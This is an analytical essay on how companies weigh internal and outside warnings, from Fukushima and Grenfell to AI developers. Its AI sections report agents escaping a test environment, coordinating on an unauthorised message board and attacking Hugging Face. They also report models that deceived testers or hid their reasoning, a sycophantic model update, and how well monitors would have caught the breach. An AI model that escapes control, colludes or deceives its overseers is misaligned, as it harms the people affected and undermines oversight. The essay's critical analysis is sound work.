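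In 2008 TEPCO calculated how high a tsunami would be if an earthquake like the one that caused a great tsunami further north in 1896 struck off Fukushima. Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011) gives the result as nearly 16 metres. The figure usually quoted is 15.7 metres.

TEPCO officials later said that Sakae Muto, one of its executives, received the result in June 2008 and approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its guidelines for estimating tsunamis. The company did not move its emergency diesel generators to higher ground in the meantime. It did not warn Japan's nuclear regulator in writing that a tsunami could exceed ten metres until 7 March 2011, according to Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted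 down.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO said the 2008 calculation was a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. No such tsunami had happened off Fukushima before. TEPCO also denied reports that the regulator had instructed it to prepare for larger tsunamis, while regulators said they had told it on 7 March to act quickly. This dispute matters little, because nobody could have rebuilt the plant's defences in the four days before the tsunami.

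The 2011 tsunami was about as high as TEPCO had calculated in 2008, but it came from a much larger earthquake than the one in the calculation. The close match was therefore partly luck and does not prove that the model was right. Managers in 2008 could reasonably have doubted the figure and asked specialists to examine the method.

However, the older design level also depended on a doubtful assumption. The engineering society had no model of a tsunami starting off Fukushima because it lacked data on past ones there. Large tsunamis may be centuries apart, so a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. TEPCO therefore demanded more proof for the alarming estimate than for the older design level.

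Uncertainty about the estimate did not justify leaving the generators unprotected while it was studied, either. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers saw a 10% chance that the estimate was sound, and that a sound estimate meant a wave of that size once every 500 years on average. The chance of such a wave during three years of study would be about 0.06%. If a flood would cost 10,000 times as much as protecting the generators, and the protection would prevent that loss, the expected saving over those three years alone would be six times the cost of the protection.

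TEPCO also could have told the regulator without waiting for the society, by labelling the figure provisional. The delay may have weakened others' warnings. In June 2009 the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura asked a government panel why it had not considered new evidence about a huge tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in the ninth century. TEPCO's estimate was based on a different earthquake, but it would have given the panel another reason to take him seriously.

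### Fire tests before the Grenfell Tower fire

At Grenfell Tower, most of the people who needed the test results were outside the companies that had them. The fire in this London block of flats killed 72 people in June 2017. According to Inside Housing, the public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a very significant reason the building had such dangerous cladding.

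Arconic made Grenfell Tower's cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or, as they did at Grenfell, fold them into box-like cassettes. The inquiry found that Arconic had known from test data since early 2005 that the cassettes were much more dangerous in a fire than the riveted panels, and had deliberately concealed the extent of the danger from the market. Arconic obtained a British product certificate in 2008 without giving the certifier the cassette test data.

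Celotex made most of the insulation. British fire tests for tall buildings burn a complete wall, including the insulation and cladding. The inquiry found that Celotex passed such a test in May 2014 with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical positions. The test report didn't mention the boards, and Celotex then marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall. Unlike Arconic, Celotex published a result, but buyers needed to know about the boards to interpret it.

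Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation at Grenfell, passed a test of one wall design in 2005. The inquiry found that Kingspan used this result for years to sell the product for tall buildings in general, although the pass applied only to the wall tested. Tests in 2007 and 2008 on walls with the newer form of the insulation were disastrous, but Kingspan kept selling it.

Arconic denies that it concealed information or misled anyone, and says that its panels were legal to sell. Even if that is true, buyers would have wanted to know that one way of fitting the panels was far more dangerous than the other.

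Celotex says independent tests since the fire have shown that the wall described in its 2014 report, without the undisclosed boards, meets the safety criteria. If so, the original claim about that wall was true, but Celotex did not have those results when it made the claim. The wall in the test also had cement-based panels, so a pass was not evidence that the insulation was safe behind Arconic's plastic-cored panels.

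Kingspan accepts that part of its business had serious failings but says they did not cause the tragedy, because the cladding was the main reason the fire spread. This is a fair point about responsibility for the deaths, but it does not affect whether Kingspan misled its customers.

The government, like manufacturers, had unpublished results. Cuffe, in *Failed by 'incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed'*, reports the inquiry's finding that central government was "well aware" of the risks. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large test for the government, which kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. An architect choosing panels for a tall building did not know these findings existed, so she could not have discounted them because of their source or timing.

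### Good reasons for withholding, and their use as cover

Organisations can have good reasons to withhold a finding. An early result may be wrong, and a list of a nuclear plant's weak points would help a saboteur. Commercial contracts and patients' privacy can also restrict what a company may publish, and AI developers cite security when they limit publication of their research. To see whether managers are using such a reason as a pretext, an investigator can ask who could have received the finding safely.

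TEPCO could have shown its regulator a provisional estimate without announcing it publicly. OceanGate could have told customers that the hull had cracked without revealing how it made the hull. The company may have had real trade secrets to protect when it sued Lochridge, but it could have asked OSHA to keep them confidential. Suing him for giving information to a safety agency also exposed him to legal costs for reporting a danger.

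It also helps to check how the organisation treated favourable results from the same method. According to the US Coast Guard, Rush took the first hull to 3,939 metres in December 2018, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. Yet its monitoring system had recorded 153 acoustic events per sensor during that dive. If a company treats one dive as enough to announce success, it cannot easily claim to need more data before disclosing a problem.

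Managers who withhold a result for a temporary reason should set a date for reconsidering the decision. If the reason is that the method is unfinished, they should record who will finish it, when, and how they will protect people until then. Without such a record, an investigator will struggle to tell a slow study from an indefinite delay.

### When silence should count as bad news

Suppressing a bad result would achieve little if buyers could infer it from a seller's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

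Suppose that every pump maker has tested its pump and knows its safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Makers can publish their scores at no cost but cannot lie about them. If none of them published, hospitals would value every pump at the average score of 50, so every maker with a score above 50 would do better by publishing. The scores of the remaining silent makers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and so on, until only a maker with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Hospitals should therefore assume the worst about any maker that stays silent.

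The argument depends on hospitals knowing that every maker has a test result. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can stop when outsiders are unsure whether a result exists. Suppose that only 75 of 100 pump makers have tested their pumps, and hospitals cannot tell which. The 25 that have not tested have nothing to publish, and their pumps average 50. Another 25 stay silent because their pumps scored below 33, with an average of about 17. The 50 silent makers' pumps together average about 33, so hospitals value each of them at 33. A maker whose pump scored 5 therefore benefits from staying silent, because hospitals cannot distinguish it from a maker that never ran a test.

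Sellers lose less by staying silent when fewer of them test their products. If only 19 of the 100 makers had tested their pumps, hospitals would value a silent maker's pump at about 47, almost as much as if they had learned nothing from the silence. A cladding buyer who does not know that the manufacturer has tested the same panel in two forms is in a similar position. Buyers who expect companies to announce any danger may even find silence reassuring.

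People can also fail to draw the right inference when they know a result exists. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* explains that they have to imagine the results a sender might have had and work out which ones the sender would have revealed. It cites Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), who found that people in a laboratory game were not suspicious enough of silence when they got no immediate feedback on their earlier decisions. Someone who buys insulation may not get useful feedback for decades, because most buildings never have a serious fire.

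Organisations sometimes stay silent for reasons other than hiding bad news. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that they may say nothing when they are unsure what their audience wants to hear. They also cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to distinguish themselves from the worst. A customer who assumed that every restaurant without a disclosed rating had poor hygiene would have avoided some of the cleanest.

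The unravelling argument also assumes that published results are complete. A manufacturer that has failed one test and passed another can publish only the pass and still appear open to buyers. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that manufacturers seeking a certificate be required to give the construction regulator the product's full testing history. With Kingspan's history, a regulator could have seen the failures that followed the 2005 pass. But a testing history would not include tests a company decided not to run, such as the inspection for hidden flaws that Lochridge wanted before anyone dived in Titan.

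## How AI developers treat adverse findings by their own staff

Most public evidence about how AI developers treat their own staff's findings comes from leaked messages, former employees and the companies' own statements, whereas the Grenfell inquiry could demand manufacturers' test records. Much of the evidence about AI developers concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI may have more leaks than its rivals, so this does not establish that it listens to its staff less than they do.

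### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*) that two OpenAI employees had emailed a warning to top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, reprinted by DT Next, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, models under test attacked outside organisations.

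The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence of the exchange. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from unnamed workers. The Times has an interest in the story because it is suing OpenAI over its use of news articles, but that matters less for an email its reporters have read than for someone's recollection. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some AI development. He did not deny the exchange in the reply the paper printed.

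The executives did answer, so the headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading. As reported, they gave the release schedule as their reason, which is a claim about the consequences of delay. They did not dispute that monitoring was poor or object to who had raised the problem. This looks more like overruling a warning than disbelieving it.

Overruling the employees on these grounds could have been reasonable if the executives had weighed the disadvantages of delay against the danger, but their reported answer mentions only the disadvantages of delay. OpenAI also had options between stopping the tests and carrying on as before. It might have added some monitoring while the tests continued, just as TEPCO could have protected its generators while specialists studied the tsunami estimate.

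The employees were criticising the tests, not reporting a fault in a model. If they were right, the company had less reason to trust its favourable results. A test that nobody watches closely will often end without a recorded problem whether or not the model is safe, so a clean result is little evidence that the model is safe.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people who said staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. The warnings were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

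In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security. Years of complaints had apparently not produced a change on that scale. But OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test the month before, which gave management new evidence, so the timing does not necessarily show that it had discounted the earlier warnings.

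### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The models in that test were running as agents, meaning they could carry out long tasks without step-by-step human instructions. They escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examined the agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, METR found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

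The attack does not by itself prove that the two employees' warning was sound, because after an incident people tend to report the warnings that fit it and leave out the others. The public record also does not show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped these agents.

One of METR's observations bears more directly on their claim. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, about two months before the attack. If nobody at OpenAI noticed, its monitoring was inadequate, regardless of what the agents did to Hugging Face.

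But METR did not establish when OpenAI found out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an investigation in September, alleges that the company knew the agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. That would be a different failure from the one the employees described, because OpenAI would have seen enough to act and chosen not to. Better monitoring alone might then have changed little. In its general response to the senators' inquiries, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

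OpenAI has since provided some evidence that closer monitoring could have helped. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company said its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. That would have been enough time to stop the agents if somebody had acted on the alarm.

A replay is an easier test than real use, because the company already knows what the attack looked like. The result is also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Suppose five of 1,000 test runs are dangerous, and the monitors flag all five along with 10% of the harmless runs. Staff would receive about 105 alarms, only five of them real. With that many false alarms, they might well have dismissed the important one, and a manager with a release date to meet would have had a reasonable justification for dismissing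 it.

Constantin also reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Whether this was suppression depends on what Casar had asked. The omission would be serious if he had asked about staff concerns, but less so if he had asked about the technical causes of the attack.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

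Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that they had raised concerns internally about possible new model designs. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and safety staff read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers feared that the new designs would make models harder to understand or control.

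OpenAI asked to inspect the researchers' phones while it was investigating a leak about its model designs. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press.

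OpenAI's research leaders said that the three safety researchers the company fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Their statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gives no details. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the stated reasons for the firings were a pretext.

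Rob Wiblin takes a similar view in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He argues that the reasons the researchers say they received were weak and differed from person to person, although OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Wang, for example, says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier and had reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. A leak inquiry covering all three would explain the simultaneous meetings, but not why the reasons were weak.

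Some evidence suggests that their opinions alone were not the cause. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety bodies, mentions a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and nobody has reported that the company dismissed them all. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter that keeping models' behaviour open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment. This evidence is compatible with the company's explanation, but also with the company punishing a few prominent people for taking their concerns to outsiders while leaving hundreds of signatories alone.

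A fairer test would compare the three with colleagues who broke the same rules but had not criticised the company. If OpenAI had found disappearing messages on a salesman's phone and only warned him, its explanation would look weak. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Employee privacy is a fair reason to withhold names, but it does not justify withholding totals.

In an earlier case, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo after a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in 2023. He argued that security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), he said the stated reason was leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company denied that his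 concerns had led to it. The apparent pattern in these two cases may not be retaliation for criticism, because people alarmed enough to write to the board may also be more willing to talk to outsiders. If so, a company that punished only leaks would still dismiss a disproportionate number of its critics.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to report problems. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the letter points to a plausible reason for that fear. The rules for working with outside investigators were still developing during the Hugging Face inquiry, and staff who are unsure what is allowed will probably be more cautious than the rules require.

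### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which it released a model despite its testers' unease. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

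OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company released despite concerns from its own staff. The automated tests before release had generally looked good, as had the A/B tests, which measured the reactions of a small number of users to the new version. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these "subjective flags" but gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

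The word "subjective" suggests that OpenAI gave the testers' warning less weight because it was an impression and the opposing evidence was numerical. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, also read OpenAI's account as a case of the company trusting automated tests and user data over the testers' impressions. The warning does not seem to have been discounted because of its source. The testers were in-house experts whose job was to notice such things, so their role and standing should have helped them. OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a late report.

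It is often sensible to give a vague impression less weight than a measurement, but the mistake may have been to trust the users' reactions too much. People tend to like flattery, so a favourable A/B test was likely whether or not the model was sycophantic. Suppose, with invented figures, that users like 80% of sound updates and 95% of sycophantic ones. A sycophantic update would then be about 1.2 times as likely to win their approval as a sound one. If one update in ten is sycophantic, a good A/B result should raise the probability of sycophancy from 10% to about 12%, so it should have slightly increased the testers' unease instead of cancelling it.

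Users' approval was also a poor independent check. OpenAI had added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests used the same kind of rating, so the model was likely to do well in those tests.

The company then changed its release rules. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

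These changes are sensible, but the new rule doesn't specify how much unease should block a release. If testers felt uneasy about 20% of sound updates, always deferring to them would block those updates too. To judge whether OpenAI now gives testers' objections the right weight, an outsider would need to know how often they object, how often the company releases the model anyway, and what happens afterwards. The published account covers a single case, chosen because it went wrong, and OpenAI wrote it a week after a public embarrassment.

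### Findings that stopped a release

OpenAI has also acted on adverse findings when doing so seriously disrupted its plans. In September 2026 it disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had detected. According to DT Next, the company paused training of its most advanced models. Days later it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that the company had planned to release the model in October and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

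This is good evidence that AI developers don't always dismiss internal or late findings. The researchers were employees, like the two who had warned about monitoring, and the planned release was only weeks away. Based on research on the completion effect, one would expect the company to continue with the release under those conditions.

OpenAI's response to the second report doesn't show that the earlier warning received a fair hearing. After July, OpenAI had much more reason to believe that a model could escape its controls. Suppose a staff report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If managers initially put the risk at 1%, the report raises their estimate to about 3%, but if they start at 30%, it raises it to 56%. Managers could therefore have treated both reports the same way and still acted only on the second. Congress was also investigating them by then, so ignoring a finding would have harmed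 the company more.

Companies have good reason to announce warnings they heeded, whereas the public usually learns about rejected warnings from leaks or accidents. The publicly known cases therefore can't be used to work out how often OpenAI accepts its staff's findings. If GPT-6.1 Astra is never released, there will also be no evidence from public use about whether the researchers were right.

### Late papers and short tests

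In 2020, Google gave lateness as one reason for rejecting a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind later chatbots. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written the paper with colleagues. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying at the company, and Google ended her employment at once. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

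Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its external deadline, although the company required two weeks. He also objected to its content, saying it ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described.

Gebru's colleagues disputed how Google had applied the rule. They said in a public statement that nearly half of papers went into internal review with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

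If those accounts are right, lateness does not explain Google's decision well, because the company tolerated it in many other papers. The comparison would be stronger if it included the approval rate for late papers that criticised technology important to Google. Google might reasonably have reviewed such papers more carefully, but then the reason would have been their subject, and it should have said so. Dean's criticism of the literature review could still have been fair, but reviewers would normally respond by asking for revisions, and Gebru's supporters complained that she had little chance to discuss them.

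A tight schedule can also limit what staff find. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Unnamed employees said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One person who worked on the tests called them sufficient but said this was not the best way to do them.

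OpenAI is not known to have set aside any adverse finding from that week, so the report is not evidence of discounting. It does suggest that OpenAI had made any serious finding harder to act on, as the pump company did when it booked the factory.

### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced stricter reviews of research papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of them said it had become harder to publish work that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rival models, and that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses, and said it regularly published them after giving the affected company time to respond.

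These restrictions limit what outsiders learn, but they do not show that DeepMind's managers disbelieve the findings. A company might keep a result secret because it takes the result seriously, and an embargo on new techniques also has an obvious commercial purpose. The claim about unflattering comparisons is more troubling. DeepMind could answer it by publishing how long it takes to clear favourable and unfavourable papers about Gemini. Without those figures, the claim depends on the accounts of staff who may have had their own papers rejected.

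A later dispute at DeepMind allows an unusual comparison, because the same objection was raised first internally and then publicly. Some of the company's British contracts barred staff from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, said he had raised the clause in a formal internal disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. On 21 October, after resigning, he posted it publicly, and another former employee described it to the BBC. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left.

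The objection was much the same in September and October, so raising it publicly probably made the difference. Publicity made the clause embarrassing, which alone could explain the change, even if managers found the objection no more convincing. The dispute was also about contracts, and Google may treat technical warnings differently. But employees who saw this could reasonably conclude that public complaints work better than internal ones. Google says that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels.

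### Doubts about models that nobody outside can test

By November 2026, the disagreement inside AI companies had moved beyond individual tests. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

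The accounts of two dozen sources show that the doubts exist but not how common they are, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. Mills's sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Neither company has published its test data, which could confirm or weaken these claims, so readers have only the sources' testimony.

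OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed one stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the agents did the damage during a test.

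Outsiders cannot demonstrate that the companies discounted these employees' concerns, because the companies had not released the models in question. But the employees' situation shows a weakness in judging how a developer treats its staff's findings by whether it releases a model. A company can appear to have listened by withholding a dangerous model from the public, yet continue to use it internally against the advice of the people who tested it.

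### What the law requires of the company

Whistleblower laws mostly protect the person who makes a report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, also places some duties on the company that receives it. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

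Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is hard to meet when the developer's explanation depends on details it does not want to disclose.

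The protection has gaps that matter for the OpenAI cases. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a programmer who notices a danger may have to rely on more general employment law. The two employees' warning about monitoring might not count as reporting a specific and substantial danger, though it could qualify if poor monitoring breached the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish and follow. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not to outside researchers, so these provisions would not protect a conversation with Greenblatt on Signal even if it was entirely about safety.

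British law is broader in that it voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern a danger to health and safety, according to IBTimes UK. DeepMind's lifetime clause was therefore probably unenforceable against a genuine safety warning. One employee feared that the clause would intimidate people anyway, since few will risk a lawsuit to test it.

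SB 53 does not require a company to believe a report or act on it. A developer could send an employee monthly updates for a year, each saying that it had considered the warning and decided to go ahead. The updates would at least leave a dated record of its reasons, which investigators usually lack. The duty to inform directors could also prevent a failure like the one before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's objection got no further than two levels below the people in charge. But a quarterly report would have been much too slow for Thiokol's engineers, who had one evening to make their case.

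## How AI developers treat adverse findings by outside evaluators

A developer cannot fire outside evaluators for reporting a fault, but they depend on it for access to the model and often for permission to publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. Because the developer controls access, it can create some of the weaknesses it later cites as reasons to doubt a finding, such as a short test or an outdated version of the model.

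### The terms on which outsiders test

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year and records the terms they give outside testers. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 editions of its *AI Safety Index*. Each entry covers the company's leading model at the time.

| Developer | Longest access, 2025 | Longest access, 2026 | Control over publication, 2026 | Outside tests finished before broad internal use, 2026 |
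|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2–3 weeks | 2–3 weeks | Company approves findings from before release | No |
| Google DeepMind | 3–5 weeks | 2–3 weeks | Company publishes its own summary | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Evaluator publishes after company review | Not specified |
| Meta | No outside tests mentioned | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| xAI | More than 5 weeks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

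Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so the gaps in its row may reflect less disclosure rather than less access. In 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version outsiders had tested.

Even three weeks can be a short time for an outside evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per successful attempt. Testers can run several attempts at once, but they have to wait for the results before designing a follow-up.

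OpenAI said in both years that outside tests had finished only after broad internal use began, which is too late for an outside warning to prevent harm from that use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models like Astra must now pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use them. But OpenAI runs these evaluations itself, so the change alone does not bring outsiders in any earlier.

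OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but they need its approval to publish anything they learned before the release. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so an evaluator's silence does not necessarily mean that a developer suppressed the findings.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

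In 2025 Anthropic gave an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. Apollo gave the model a goal and told it to pursue that goal at all costs. The checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it to the public or to its own staff.

Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, when it released a later version. It said the early checkpoint had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a customer gives a model. Anthropic's staff had found similar behaviour in their own tests of that checkpoint. They found that they had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of its training, and believed later training had largely solved the problem.

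Anthropic discounted Apollo's advice because of its timing, not its source. It did not question Apollo's competence or motives, and it did not hide the advice. Anthropic could also name a cause and describe a repair, which was a better argument than simply saying the model had changed. Its own tests had detected the fault in the early checkpoint, so a better result on the later version was evidence of improvement.

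The repair has the same weakness as the rewritten restart code in the pump example, because Anthropic's staff made it, tested it themselves and had a model to release. The system card reports no repeat of Apollo's tests on the final version. Government institutes in the US and Britain also tested the model before release, but they focused on dangerous capabilities such as hacking, not on deception.

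Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 20% chance that the fault had survived the extra training, and that Anthropic's tests would catch a surviving fault 70% of the time and clear a sound model 95% of the time. A clean result would lower the chance of a fault to about 7%, and a second clean result from Apollo, with the same error rates and independent errors, would lower it to about 2%. Repeating the tests would probably have taken Apollo little extra work because it had already built them. So although Anthropic had good reason to give the old finding less weight, it had much less reason not to get a new one.

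According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, sent Anthropic their initial findings so that it could try to reproduce them on both the checkpoints and the final version. This reduces the risk that the findings don't apply to the final version, though Anthropic still runs the last test. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 on pre-release checkpoints in 2026, so any reassuring results may also be out of date and should be treated with the same caution.

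### Recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall such a model, so a warning after release is nearly useless. Before release, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious group might achieve. They asked outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, to criticise the method.

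OpenAI reported in the model card that it had acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. These were nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent (75%) and two of the other ten (20%). The difference suggests that OpenAI paid attention to how much each point mattered.

The company also gave reasons for its main refusals:

- The reviewers wanted every test to give the model several attempts and count the best one. OpenAI tried this on one test and decided that the small gain did not justify the cost of extending it to the rest.
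- They wanted OpenAI to drop a set of questions about laboratory procedures that might give false reassurance. OpenAI kept it so that readers could compare models on a public test, and said the suggested replacement was unsuitable.
- They proposed a different way to compare gpt-oss with closed models that refuse to answer some questions. OpenAI thought the results would not be informative.

None of these reasons concerns who the reviewers were or when they reported. The second is the least convincing, because applying a misleading test to more models does not make it less misleading. But OpenAI wrote the list itself and decided what counted as acting on a recommendation. Readers had no reviewer's account until METR published its summary on 23 October, 11 weeks after the release.

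### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Such reviews are still rare. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute examined nine leading models and found no mention of an independent review of the developer's own danger tests for any of them.

The first review, by METR (2025), covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people using it. Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, the behaviour of released models, and trials of models with deliberately planted faults. Anthropic supplied its unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but some parts needed more analysis.

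In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report. The report assessed the risks of AI that automates AI research, and relied partly on a survey of how people used Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the report did not adequately show the risk to be as low as Anthropic said, but it did not claim that the risk was high. It criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

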